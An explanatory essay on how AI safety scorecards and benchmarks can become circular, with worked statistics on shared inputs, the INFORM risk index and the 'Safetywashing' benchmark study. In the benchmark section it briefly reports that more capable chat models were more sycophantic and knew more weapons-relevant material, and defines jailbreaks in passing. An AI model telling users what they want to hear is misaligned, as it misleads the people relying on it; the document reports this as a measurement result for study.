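# Circularity in AI safety scorecards: when capacity is counted as low risk

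## What do AI safety scorecards measure, and where can they become circular?

AI safety scorecards grade companies or countries on how they handle the risks of artificial intelligence. Research groups, consultancies and campaigning organisations publish them, often every year, as letter grades, scores out of 100 or rankings. Newspapers report them and governments consult them. Many of the scores rest largely on capacity, meaning the resources, institutions, rules and staff that a company or country has for developing or governing AI, but a reader can easily take a high grade to mean low risk. If someone then measures risk with the same ingredients, strong capacity will go together with low measured risk, whatever the true risk is.

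AI safety scorecards fall into three groups. One group rates the companies that build the leading models. For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F, using public documents and a company survey.

National readiness indices rank countries by how prepared they are to adopt or govern AI. The *Government AI Readiness Index* (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy Oxford Insights, scores 195 countries on 69 indicators grouped into six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience.

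Responsible-AI scorecards are closer to human rights monitoring. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) scores 135 countries on their AI laws and programmes, the work of their civil society groups, and background conditions such as the rule of law.

Iida and colleagues ask how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public", while Adeleke and colleagues ask whether it is putting mechanisms for responsible AI in place. These are different questions from how likely AI is to harm people in that country and how severe the harm would be.

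### How publishers build a single score

The national scorecards are mostly composite indicators. A composite indicator is a single score that its makers produce by rescaling, weighting and combining several separate measurements. The standard manual is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which statisticians at the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, wrote with colleagues at the European Commission. It has ten steps, but the core of the job is to choose indicators, put them on a common scale, weight them and combine them. (Company ratings can be looser. The Future of Life Institute lets its reviewers weigh the evidence at their own discretion and then averages their grades.)

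Suppose a council grades its beaches on three indicators: the number of lifeguards, the share of opening hours that a written patrol plan covers, and the number of serious accidents per 100,000 swims.

These come in different units, so the council rescales them. The commonest method, min-max, takes a beach's value, subtracts the lowest value on the coast and divides by the distance between the lowest and the highest:

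score = 100 × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

If the best-staffed beach has 20 lifeguards and the worst has none, a beach with 8 gets 40 points. Accident rates need one more step, because a high rate is bad. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* tells builders to reverse such indicators so that a higher score always means better performance. If accident rates on the coast run from 0 to 10 per 100,000 swims, a beach with a rate of 9 gets 10 points.

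Then come the weights and the sum. Here are two invented beaches under three equally respectable recipes.

| | Lifeguards | Patrol plan | Accident record | Equal weights | Half the weight on accidents | Equal weights, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Beach | 100 | 100 | 10 | **70** | 55 | 46 |
| South Beach | 40 | 40 | 100 | 60 | **70** | **54** |

North Beach has close to the worst accident record on the coast, yet it ranks first when the three indicators are weighted equally. This is partly because staffing is double counted. Lifeguards and patrol plans both reflect how well the council staffs a beach, so staffing gets two thirds of the total weight. The OECD warns that when two indicators move together, whatever they both measure gets the sum of their weights. A plain average also lets a high score on one indicator offset a low score on another at a fixed rate. A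 geometric mean, which here is the cube root of the product of the three scores, makes a very low score harder to offset and puts South Beach ahead.

Choosing a different recipe is not cheating. Weights are "essentially value judgements", in the OECD's words, and that includes equal weights, which can hide the lack of any evidence for a better choice. Still, the water is the same whichever recipe is used to score it.

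### Capacity, capability, and what actually happened

The lifeguards and the patrol plan are capacity. In AI, capacity includes a national safety institute, an AI law, a company's red team (staff who attack its models to find weaknesses) and a public computing centre.

Capability is what an AI model can do, as measured by general tests of knowledge, reasoning and action. It is easy to confuse with capacity, partly because some kinds of capacity produce capability. Iida and colleagues give credit for computing power and for a mature AI sector, which is sensible if the question is how much good a government can get out of AI. But chips and engineers also go into building models that can do damage, so it is far from obvious that they should count toward safety.

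Capability is also an imperfect measure of risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

These measures can also be divided into process measures and outcome measures. A process measure records what an organisation does or publishes about safety, such as a policy or an audit. An outcome measure records what happened, whether harm, a near miss or a failure under test. The patrol plan is a process measure and the accident record is an outcome measure.

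The OECD similarly distinguishes inputs, processes and outputs, and says composite indicators too often mix them. Its example is an innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products. An index of innovation performance should count only the products, or the products per unit of spending. By the same reasoning, an index of safety performance should count harms and failures, and leave policies out.

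Publishers who rely on process measures have a reasonable defence, because outcomes are hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on how common and how severe AI harms are remains limited for most risks. For rare disasters, a clean record may also be luck. It is therefore reasonable to assess a company's safety processes, but this requires some evidence that companies with good processes have fewer accidents than they otherwise would, and that the documented processes match what the companies do. The Future of Life Institute calls stated commitments at three of the companies it grades an unreliable proxy for their actual safety practice.

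### Hazard, exposure and residual risk

Safety engineers have long distinguished hazards from risks, a distinction the scorecards leave out. A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as a rip current or a dangerous ability of a model. A risk combines the probability and severity of that harm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that writers on AI often use the words interchangeably. In Khlaaf's example, a language model that produces text biased against some groups is a hazard. To determine the risk, an assessor must add a severity ("critical" in this case, since discrimination or incitement could injure several people) and a likelihood (between one in a thousand and one in ten).

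Likelihood depends heavily on exposure. For example, a rip current can't drown anyone if nobody visits the beach. In disaster planning, PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* uses "exposure" for the people, housing and infrastructure in hazard-prone areas. For AI, it means how many people, systems or hours of use a hazard can affect.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards, and there is nearly always some. For example, *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, notes that filters trained on past attacks may miss new kinds. Someone then has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that in safety-critical engineering, a named "risk owner" makes that decision and either accepts the risk or spends more on reducing it.

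In the example of the two beaches, North Beach lies on a rip current that would cause 45 accidents per 100,000 swims if nobody kept watch. Its excellent lifeguards prevent four out of five, which leaves 9. South Beach sits in a sheltered bay, where a few lifeguards have almost nothing to do, and it has no accidents. North Beach therefore has both better safeguards and a higher residual risk. If it is also the more popular beach, with a million swims a year, it has 90 accidents a year.

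The council probably sent its lifeguards to North Beach because of the current, since capacity tends to go where people see danger. The same may be true in AI, where the companies with the most capable models have the most reason to hire safety staff. If so, a large safety team could be a sign of a large hazard as well as a defence against it.

Capacity can still be part of a measure of risk. *Disaster risk*, from the United Nations disaster office (UNDRR), defines disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. Vulnerability here means whatever makes some people easier to hurt than others, such as being a weak swimmer. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) uses nearly the same four terms for AI, with "response" in place of capacity. Problems arise when a measure uses capacity alone or as a substitute for the other three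 terms.

### Where the circle can close

The simplest case of circularity occurs within a single index. If a publisher counts lifeguards, labels the total "safety", and then reports that beaches with more lifeguards are safer, the finding is true by definition, however dangerous the water is.

*CORTEX* (2025), a scheme for scoring the risk of individual AI systems, contains a milder AI version of this circularity. Assessors derive one component, residual risk, from governance maturity models, which are checklists of how well-developed an organisation's controls are. A system without version logging, human oversight, monitoring after release or a fallback will probably get a high value, between 0.75 and 0.85. Missing controls are a fair reason for worry, but these values can't be used as evidence that mature governance goes with low residual risk, because the scoring rule already assumes it.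 The problem applies to that component and not to *CORTEX* as a whole, which also has a separate term for exposure.

Circularity can arise between two indices when they have a shared input, meaning a measurement or source of data that enters two scores which somebody then compares. For example, if two rival guidebooks rate beaches using lifeguard numbers from the same council register, agreement between their rankings is not independent confirmation.

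National AI scorecards can easily become circular. Adeleke and colleagues take 15 of their 38 indicators from existing datasets, including the International Telecommunication Union's Global Cybersecurity Index and the World Bank's measure of the rule of law. Reusing data is normal and saves work, but any other ranking that includes the same cybersecurity data will agree with theirs to some extent for that reason alone. The OECD describes the same problem with indices of sustainable development. Most of them include some measure of GDP, so an analyst should remove it before correlating the index with GDP.

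Removing the part two indices share may not be enough, since they can also correlate because both track a country's wealth. The European Commission advises index builders to check for a strong correlation with GDP or population.

Circularity can arise in the reader's interpretation even when every calculation is correct. If the council publishes a ranking of its best-equipped beaches and North Beach comes first, a family may read "best-equipped" as "safest" and swim into the current. The OECD warns that the big-picture results of composite indicators may lead users, especially policymakers, to draw simplistic conclusions. This mistake is easier to make in AI because, as Khlaaf points out, people often confuse risk management, an organisation's continuing effort to find and handle its risks, with risk assessment, which evaluates the risks of a particular system. A good mark for risk management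 can't replace an assessment of the system itself.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that an index of a country's "AI maturity" measures conformity to a model of maturity that outsiders wrote, and that a state which accepts the index "begins to govern toward the index". The state's score will then rise because it is doing what the index counts, even if its citizens are no safer.

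It would be unfair to blame the publishers for all of this, because many of them do not claim that a high score means low risk. Adeleke and colleagues state that their index does not directly assess whether governance measures work or measure the real-world impacts of AI systems. Iida and colleagues accurately describe their work as a measure of readiness. Other publishers put the word "safety" in the title, as with the Global Index for AI Safety, which ranks countries, but a title does not show what went into the score.

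Each index therefore has to be tested for circularity separately, against both its components and the claims people make about its total. One useful check is whether the score would get noticeably worse if harm increased while the laws, staff and policies stayed the same. The council's index barely passes, because with equal weights North Beach could fall to the worst accident record on the coast and still outscore South Beach by 67 points to 60.

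## How do shared inputs create a correlation?

Karl Pearson, one of the founders of modern statistics, described the basic problem in 1897. Biologists of his day liked to work with ratios, such as the length of one bone divided by the length of another. Pearson showed that if someone takes two unrelated lengths and divides both by the same third length, the two ratios will correlate. (A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. It is positive if two quantities tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero if there is no such tendency.)

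Frets (1937), in *The relation of head-length and head-index of Johannsen and the spurious correlation*, retells Pearson's illustration of an imp who shuffles a set of measurements so that numbers from the same body are no longer together. Ratios calculated from the shuffled numbers still correlate rather strongly. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives a correlation of about 0.5 for three bones grouped at random. Both ratios divide by the length of the third bone, so both are large when it is short and small when it is long.

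Pearson called this "spurious correlation". According to Frets, Pearson found it in data on the personal errors of observers and needed some time to realise that it had nothing to do with how the observers judged.

The more recent name is mathematical coupling, meaning a correlation between two scores that arises because one contains the other or both share a part. *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs (DAGs)* (Berrie, Arnold and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to a 1981 paper by Archie in a surgical journal. The term covers more than ratios, and *When is a correlation between non-independent variables “spurious”?* (2004) simulates the effect for products and sums as well.

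Berrie and colleagues also point out that these correlations are real, although the word "spurious" suggests otherwise. Two ratios with a common denominator do move together. The mistake is to overlook the shared part and attribute the correlation to something else. Berrie and colleagues think this is more likely when a score has many components, and AI indices often have dozens.

### Two averages with some indicators in common

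Suppose two indices each average m indicators, and k of those indicators are the same in both. To isolate the effect of the overlap, assume that all the indicators are independent of one another and equally variable, with variance 1. Write S for the sum of the shared indicators, and P and Q for the sums of the others:

A = (S + P) / m

B = (S + Q) / m

The correlation between A and B is their covariance (how much they vary together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. P and Q are unrelated to each other and to S, so only S contributes to the covariance:

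cov(A, B) = var(S) / m² = k / m²

var(A) = var(B) = m / m² = 1 / m

corr(A, B) = (k / m²) / (1 / m) = k / m

So the correlation equals the shared fraction, k/m. If the second index scores the shared indicators in the opposite direction, the correlation is −k/m.

Pearson's 0.5 is an example. Logarithms turn division into subtraction, so on a logarithmic scale each of his two ratios has two parts, and the ratios share one of them. This gives a correlation of k/m = 1/2, provided the three lengths vary by about the same percentage.

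An AI readiness index might have ten indicators, including a safety institute, an AI law, a cybersecurity score and the rule of law. Someone else might build an AI risk index, also with ten indicators, that counts the absence of those same four things as risk. The two indices would correlate at about −0.4 even if the other twelve indicators were random numbers. With 135 countries, as in the Global Index on Responsible AI, that correlation would easily pass an ordinary significance test, because two unrelated scores would produce one that strong by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. A newspaper could then report that well-prepared countries face less AI risk, even though the correlation came entirely from the four shared indicators.

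### How hazard can rise while reported risk falls

Here the overlap made a correlation out of nothing. It can also turn a positive relationship into a negative one, which is worse.

Let C be capacity and H be hazard, each with variance 1, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between them. There is some reason to expect ρ to be positive, since capacity tends to go where people see danger. A publisher wants to give credit for safeguards, so it reports risk as hazard minus some multiple of capacity:

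R = H − λC

The multiplier λ (lambda) is the number of points of risk that the publisher takes off for each point of capacity. The correlation between capacity and reported risk then follows in three lines:

cov(C, R) = cov(C, H) − λ var(C) = ρ − λ

var(R) = var(H) + λ² var(C) − 2λ cov(C, H) = 1 + λ² − 2ρλ

corr(C, R) = (ρ − λ) / √(1 + λ² − 2ρλ)

With ρ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the numerator is −0.5 and the denominator is 1, so the correlation is −0.5. Reported risk falls as capacity rises, even though hazard rises too.

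Three invented beaches are enough to reproduce these numbers exactly:

| | Lifeguards (C) | Hazard (H) | Reported risk (H − C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Beach | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harbour Beach | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| East Beach | 3 | 2 | −1 |

East Beach has the most lifeguards and West Beach the fewest. The water at East Beach is twice as hazardous, yet East Beach gets the lowest reported risk of the three.

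The bottom of the fraction is a standard deviation and can't be negative, so the sign depends only on whether λ is larger than ρ. The world determines ρ, but the author of the index picks λ. If ρ stays at 0.5, these are the results for different choices:

| λ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of capacity with reported risk | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.50 | −0.87 |

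An author can end up on the right-hand side of this table without having an agenda. If capacity gets a share w of the total weight and hazard gets the rest, λ equals w/(1 − w), and the sign flips once w exceeds ρ/(1 + ρ). For ρ = 0.5, that threshold is one third. Equal weights, the usual default, already give λ = 1.

Subtracting capacity can be valid. If each point of capacity removes β points of risk, then residual risk is H − βC and the correct λ is β. But this makes λ a factual claim about how well capacity protects people, which has to be checked against outcomes. Suppose β is 0.2 and the publisher uses λ = 1. True residual risk then correlates with capacity at +0.33, while the published risk score correlates with it at −0.5, so readers would get both the direction and the size of the relationship wrong.

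This has happened in medicine. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* (Tu, 2016) cites a study of a screening test that divides the level of the hormone aldosterone by the activity of the enzyme renin. Aldosterone and renin activity were weakly correlated (about 0.22), but their ratio correlated strongly with renin activity (about −0.84). The researchers took this as a finding about the test, but a strong negative correlation was to be expected because renin activity was the ratio's denominator.

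A bigger dispute concerns recovery from strokes. Several studies reported that patients' early scores predict 80 to 90% or more of the variation in how much they recover, which is extraordinarily high for human behaviour. But recovery is the later score minus the early score. Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018), in *Recovery after stroke*, show that correlations of this kind will be extreme whenever later scores vary much less than early ones, whether or not the early scores predict anything. Their formula is a more general form of the one above, with the early score in place of capacity and the later score in place of hazard. If the two scores are independent and equally variable, the early score still correlates with "recovery" at −0.71. Hope and colleagues conclude only that these correlations fail to establish the stroke researchers' rule, not that the rule is false. *Proportional Recovery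 After Stroke*, a reply to the critics, calls the problem a "supposed" confound.

Hope and colleagues discuss a study of language recovery in which early scores and improvement correlated at about −0.9. Given how much the early and later scores varied, they calculate that this result could arise only if the two sets of scores correlated at either about 0.78 or zero. Similarly, when λ is large, a strong negative correlation between capacity and reported risk in a published index is compatible with very different relationships between capacity and hazard, so the relationship can't be inferred from that correlation alone.

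### Multiplication: the INFORM Risk Index

Many risk measures multiply their parts instead of subtracting them. A well-documented example is the INFORM Risk Index, which the European Commission runs with United Nations and humanitarian partners to rate 191 countries on their risk of humanitarian crises. The Joint Research Centre's *INFORM Risk Methodology* gives this formula:

Risk = (Hazard & Exposure)^(1/3) × (Vulnerability)^(1/3) × (Lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

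The hazard and exposure score covers natural and human threats, such as earthquakes and armed conflict, and the people exposed to them. Vulnerability covers the social and economic weaknesses of the population. Lack of coping capacity covers government institutions and infrastructure. Each score runs from 0 to 10, with 10 the worst. Because the formula multiplies the three scores, risk is zero if any one of them is zero. A cyclone poses no risk if nobody lives in its path, and in theory a country that could cope perfectly would face no risk from it either.

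A country that scores 8 on hazard, 4 on vulnerability and 2 on lack of coping capacity has a risk score of 4, the cube root of their product, 64. A second country with half the hazard, the same vulnerability and a score of 8 on lack of coping capacity has a risk score of 5.0. The first country therefore has the lower risk score despite having twice the hazard. Any country that halves its lack of coping capacity score will cut its risk score by 21%, whatever its hazard and vulnerability scores.

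Logarithms again show that this is the earlier calculation in another form:

log Risk = ⅓ (log Hazard & Exposure + log Vulnerability + log Lack of coping capacity)

Lack of capacity is capacity with the sign reversed, so on a logarithmic scale the formula adds hazard and subtracts capacity with equal weight. This amounts to λ = 1 if hazard and capacity are equally variable.

The centre's own statisticians, Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024), report in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index* that lack of coping capacity correlates with the overall index at 0.82, but with hazard and exposure at only 0.48 and with natural hazards alone at 0.15. Part of the 0.82 arises because lack of coping capacity is one of the three dimensions that make up the index. If the three were unrelated and equally variable, each would still correlate with their average at 1/√3, or about 0.58.

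In INFORM, countries with more hazard tend to have less coping capacity, mostly because of human hazards such as conflict. The coupling therefore exaggerates a real pattern, whereas for the beaches it reversed one.

Individual countries can still look like East Beach. Japan has the highest natural hazard score in the index, 8.3, but its overall score, which also includes conflict and vulnerability, is 2.3, in the "low" risk class. That may be a sensible estimate of Japan's chances of needing humanitarian aid, which is what INFORM is for. But the score isn't evidence that Japan's coping capacity works, because that assumption is built into the score.

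### Coupling, common causes and real protection

Shared inputs are only one possible explanation for a correlation between capacity and low risk. A third factor may cause both, or capacity may actually protect people.

The easiest way to tell coupling from a real effect is to ask what would happen if only capacity changed. Suppose the council doubles the number of lifeguards. Fewer people will drown if lifeguards really protect swimmers. If the link between staffing and safety is pure coupling, the reported risk will drop as soon as a clerk updates the register, but just as many people will drown as before.

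With a common cause, neither of these happens. Suppose rich towns pay for more lifeguards and also for swimming lessons, and only the lessons prevent drownings. Staffing and drownings will then correlate, even though extra lifeguards would make no difference and even if the accident figures come from the hospital and share no data with the staffing figures. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) defines two things as having a common cause if they are not independent but changing either would not change the other. Its example is that children who sleep with a light on are more often short-sighted, because short-sighted parents tend to have short-sighted children and are also more likely to set up night lights.

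National income is the obvious common cause for countries. Richer countries can afford ministries, statistics offices, research institutes, hospitals and functioning courts. In INFORM, the measure of development and deprivation has a correlation of 0.96 with the infrastructure part of coping capacity, although the two belong to different dimensions of the index. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek treat correlations above 0.95 as a sign of possible double counting.

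Trying to remove a common cause can also introduce coupling. In an example from *Ratios* (2007), a researcher wonders whether storks bring babies. Larger counties have more women, and so more babies, and also more storks. The researcher therefore divides both storks and babies by the number of women, and now has two ratios with the same denominator, as Pearson's biologists did. The division removes the effect of county size only if babies and storks are strictly proportional to the number of women. In this example they aren't, so the division itself creates a relationship between storks and babies.

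This matters in practice because national indices contain many figures per head of population. Berrie and colleagues give the example of GDP per head and carbon emissions per head, where population is a common cause of both totals and the denominator of both ratios. They recommend using the undivided totals and adjusting for population in a regression, which estimates the effect of population instead of assuming that the totals are strictly proportional to it.

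### Checks for overlap

The most direct check is to remove the shared inputs from one of the two scores and recalculate the correlation. For INFORM, a researcher can test whether countries that cope badly face more danger by comparing coping capacity with hazard and exposure, which gives a correlation of 0.48 instead of 0.82.

This works only if the researcher can find all the overlap. INFORM includes several composite scores, such as the Human Development Index and the Corruption Perceptions Index. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek warn that the contents of such scores may duplicate other indicators. A researcher who compares only indicator names will miss any such duplication.

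Removing shared indicators also leaves common causes in place. In the earlier example, two ten-indicator indices have four indicators in common. If any two different indicators correlate at 0.3 because rich countries do better on all of them, the indices correlate at 0.89 (or −0.89 if one is scored in the opposite direction). Removing the four shared indicators from the second index lowers this only to 0.76. Most of the correlation therefore comes from national wealth rather than the overlap, and the remaining 0.76 doesn't prove that capacity protects people.

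Leaving capacity out of a risk score also has a drawback. If capacity does reduce harm, the score measures the danger before safeguards rather than the residual risk.

Another check keeps the shared inputs and compares the observed correlation with the one that overlap alone would produce. Frets did this by hand with head measurements from 1,149 men. Anthropologists had noticed that longer heads tend to have a lower head index, which is breadth divided by length, and Frets found a correlation of −0.426 between length and index. He then listed the breadths in reverse order, so that each length was paired with another man's breadth, and the correlation became −0.698. Because overlap alone produced a stronger negative correlation than the real heads did, Frets concluded that length and breadth have a small positive relationship. He also concluded that there was no support for his earlier explanation,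 in which growth in one direction compensates for growth in the other.

Testing a correlation against the right baseline instead of zero can reverse the conclusion. Tu re-examined 47 gum lesions whose depth dentists had measured before and after surgery. Initial depth correlated at 0.354 with the percentage improvement, and a standard test against zero gave p = 0.015, which suggests that deeper lesions improve proportionally more. But initial depth is also used to calculate the percentage. Tu calculates that if depth made no difference to the percentage improvement, the correlation would be about 0.63. The observed correlation is significantly lower, so deeper lesions improved proportionally less.

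The same check would reveal the sign reversal in an AI index. With λ = 1, shuffling the hazard scores among countries and recalculating R gives a correlation between capacity and reported risk of about −0.71. The published correlation in the worked example was −0.5, which is less negative and is therefore evidence that capacity and hazard rise together. Without the shuffled result for comparison, −0.5 could be misread as a sign that countries with more capacity face less hazard.

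Frets also subtracted one correlation from the other to get the "organic" part, as Pearson's followers had done. This method is too simple to give the right size. In the worked example, it gives 0.21, which has the right sign but is well below the true correlation of 0.5 between capacity and hazard.

The shuffled baseline also assumes that the ingredients are completely unrelated. Tu points out that this is often unrealistic, since measurements of the same patient before and after treatment usually correlate. Hazard and capacity in the same country probably correlate too, if only through income. Any correlation beyond the baseline could still come from a common cause.

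The last check is to vary the weights. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek recalculated INFORM 5,000 times with different weights, ways of filling in missing data and versions of the averaging formula. Only 17 of the 191 countries landed most often in a risk class other than their published one. This is good evidence that the classes don't depend on small technical choices.

It is not evidence about coupling, though. The weight on lack of coping capacity ranged from 0.25 to 0.41, so capacity was part of the risk score in all 5,000 versions. In the worked example, moving λ by 25% either way gives correlations between −0.28 and −0.65. An auditor could call the negative sign robust, even though hazard rises with capacity throughout. The sign changes only when λ falls below 0.5, so a useful test has to vary the weight on capacity down to zero and report the weight at which the conclusion reverses.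 Even that test won't determine the correct λ, which depends on how much harm falls when capacity rises.

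## Do safety benchmarks measure safety or general capability?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Some benchmarks test capability, with school mathematics or medical exam questions, and others test safety. The two kinds can overlap, as two country indices can. Anyone can check country indices for duplicates because each one lists its indicators. Overlap between benchmarks is harder to find because scores on both may depend on the same skill even when they have no questions in common.

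Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured the overlap between safety and general capability for dozens of models and safety benchmarks. Safetywashing means presenting an improvement in general capability as an improvement in safety. A developer can do this without lying. It trains a larger model, which scores higher on a "safety" benchmark because it has learned more, and then reports progress on safety.

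### From a table of scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues started with a table that had a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine, logic and common sense. They rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1.

Next they reduced each row to one number. The first principal component of a table is the weighted sum of its columns that spreads the models out as far as possible. (The squared weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise anyone could increase the spread by using bigger weights.)

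capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's rescaled score on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. If the 12 benchmarks were uncorrelated, this component would explain about a twelfth of the variance. It explained 70.8% across 26 chat models, which are further trained to follow instructions, and 78.3% across 27 base models, which are trained only to continue text. A model that is good at one of these tests is usually good at the others, so a single capability score loses fairly little information.

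A plain average would probably have worked too. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarises the work on the forum LessWrong. A reader there asked why the team had not simply averaged the benchmark scores. adamk replied that the component gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the models well, but that averaging would likely produce very similar results.

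For the last step, the researchers scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer. They ranked the models by capability and by safety, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings (a Spearman correlation).

For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 0.815. Among the chat models, capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.675 on average. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low.

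### Which safety benchmarks follow capability

These are the main results for chat models. The paper prints correlations as percentages, so 0.787 appears there as 78.7%.

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench (an AI grades conversations) | 0.787 |
| | Chatbot Arena (users vote for the better of two replies) | 0.621 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 0.812 |
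| Oversight of advanced models | GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 0.777 |
| Ethics | ETHICS (recognising moral norms) | 0.822 |
| | MACHIAVELLI (behaviour in text adventure games) | −0.499 |
| | Sycophancy (repeating the user's preferred answer) | −0.668 |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval (decisions about different groups) | 0.332 |
| | CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 0.285 |
| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.373 |
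| Calibration* | Brier score | 0.955 |
| | Root-mean-square calibration error | 0.201 |
| Adversarial robustness | ANLI (questions written to fool older models) | 0.815 |
| | Jailbreaks (three methods) | −0.284 to −0.428 |
| Weaponization risk | WMDP (biological, chemical and cyber knowledge) | −0.811 to −0.875 |

*Correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

The researchers counted around half of the benchmarks as following capability closely. Ranking models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them, gave similar figures, such as 0.798 for MT-Bench. A developer could therefore expect a better MT-Bench score just from spending more on training.

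A benchmark's name doesn't reliably show whether it measures safety or general capability. BBQ tests social bias. In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so a model that picks a person is relying on a stereotype. Another version adds the missing information, which turns the question into reading comprehension, and scores on this version have a correlation of 0.768 with capability. The BBQ paper clearly presented this second version as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result.

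Tests of adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail, also differ in how they relate to capability. Scores on older tests with misleading or altered text mostly rise with capability, but resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, does not.

In calibration, the reason for the difference is plain arithmetic. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true. If a model always states the same confidence c and is right a share p of the time, then

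Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

and lower is better. The first term is the calibration error, while the second depends only on accuracy. A modest model that is right 60% of the time and says it is 60% sure has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.24. An overconfident model that claims certainty and is right 90% of the time gets 0.10, so it appears to be better calibrated. This is mathematical coupling, since accuracy is one of the parts of the score. The root-mean-square error keeps only the first term, and the correlation falls from 0.955 to 0.201.

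### Measures that get worse

The negative numbers in the table matter as much as the positive ones. WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, so a right answer lowers the safety score. More capable models know more of this material and therefore pose a greater hazard. The more capable chat models were also more sycophantic, meaning they were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

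An average can hide this. Here are two invented models, with the last benchmark scored by the share of weapons questions the model gets wrong:

| | Truthfulness | Human preference | Ethics knowledge | Weapons questions wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40 | 45 | 50 | 75 | 53 |
| Large model | 70 | 80 | 80 | 35 | 66 |

The large model gains 13 points of "safety" while its accuracy on weapons questions rises from 25% to 65%. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a similar comparison between two real models, GPT-5 and GPT-2. GPT-5 knows more and writes more coherently, but evaluators may judge it less safe because it can help with weapon design and GPT-2 can't.

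### When capable models really are safer

A high correlation with general capability doesn't make a safety benchmark invalid, because more capable models may actually fail less often. For example, a model that knows more medicine will probably give fewer dangerous answers about drug doses, and a test that records this is measuring a real difference in safety.

Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, but they argue that safety research should aim for differential progress, meaning improvements in safety beyond those that come with capability anyway. Researchers should therefore work on problems that don't shrink as models grow. Similarly, if the children of a seaside town become better swimmers every year, drownings will fall whatever the council does. The beaches really will be safer, but the council's safety officer won't deserve credit for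 that improvement.

This answer is useful to a funder choosing between research projects, or to anyone deciding how much credit a company deserves. It is less useful to someone who wants to know how likely a model is to cause harm, since it makes no difference to them whether safety research or a bigger training run reduced the false answers. They should care that the same growth in capability raises other risks, so a truthfulness score can't measure safety as a whole.

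I think the second objection from the LessWrong discussion is more damaging to the method. A commenter called shash42 pointed out that newer models are more capable and have probably also had more safety work, so release date could be a common cause of both. The correlation would then reflect the field's recent history more than the benchmark. If developers started removing weapons knowledge from their newest models, the WMDP correlation could even turn positive while the questions stayed the same. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include.

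adamk agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on the choice of models and capability tests, but defended them as a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will persist as models grow. The forum summary had already made a prediction of this kind. Truthfulness was less correlated with scale among weaker models than it later became, and adamk and colleagues thought the same might happen with sycophancy.

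Another commenter asked about slope, or how much a benchmark's score changes with capability. A benchmark can rank models in exactly the order of their capability even if the best and worst differ by a single point. No company would advertise a one-point gain as a breakthrough, so a high correlation makes safetywashing possible only if scores also change substantially with capability.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

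The best models are now far more capable than the chat models of 2024. Researchers have since tested parts of the finding on newer models, with mixed results.

Later evidence still supports the idea of a single capability score. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the first principal component explains 79.4% of the variance in capability benchmarks among frontier models, about as much as Ren and colleagues found.

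Safety benchmarks agree with one another less than capability benchmarks do. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave eight safety benchmarks to 192 models and analysed the 134 with complete scores. One factor explained only 47% of the differences in scores. Three factors explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares four benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools and take actions. The benchmarks' rankings of 12 models had an agreement of 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings, which is no better than chance. If safety benchmarks were all capability tests, they would agree far more.

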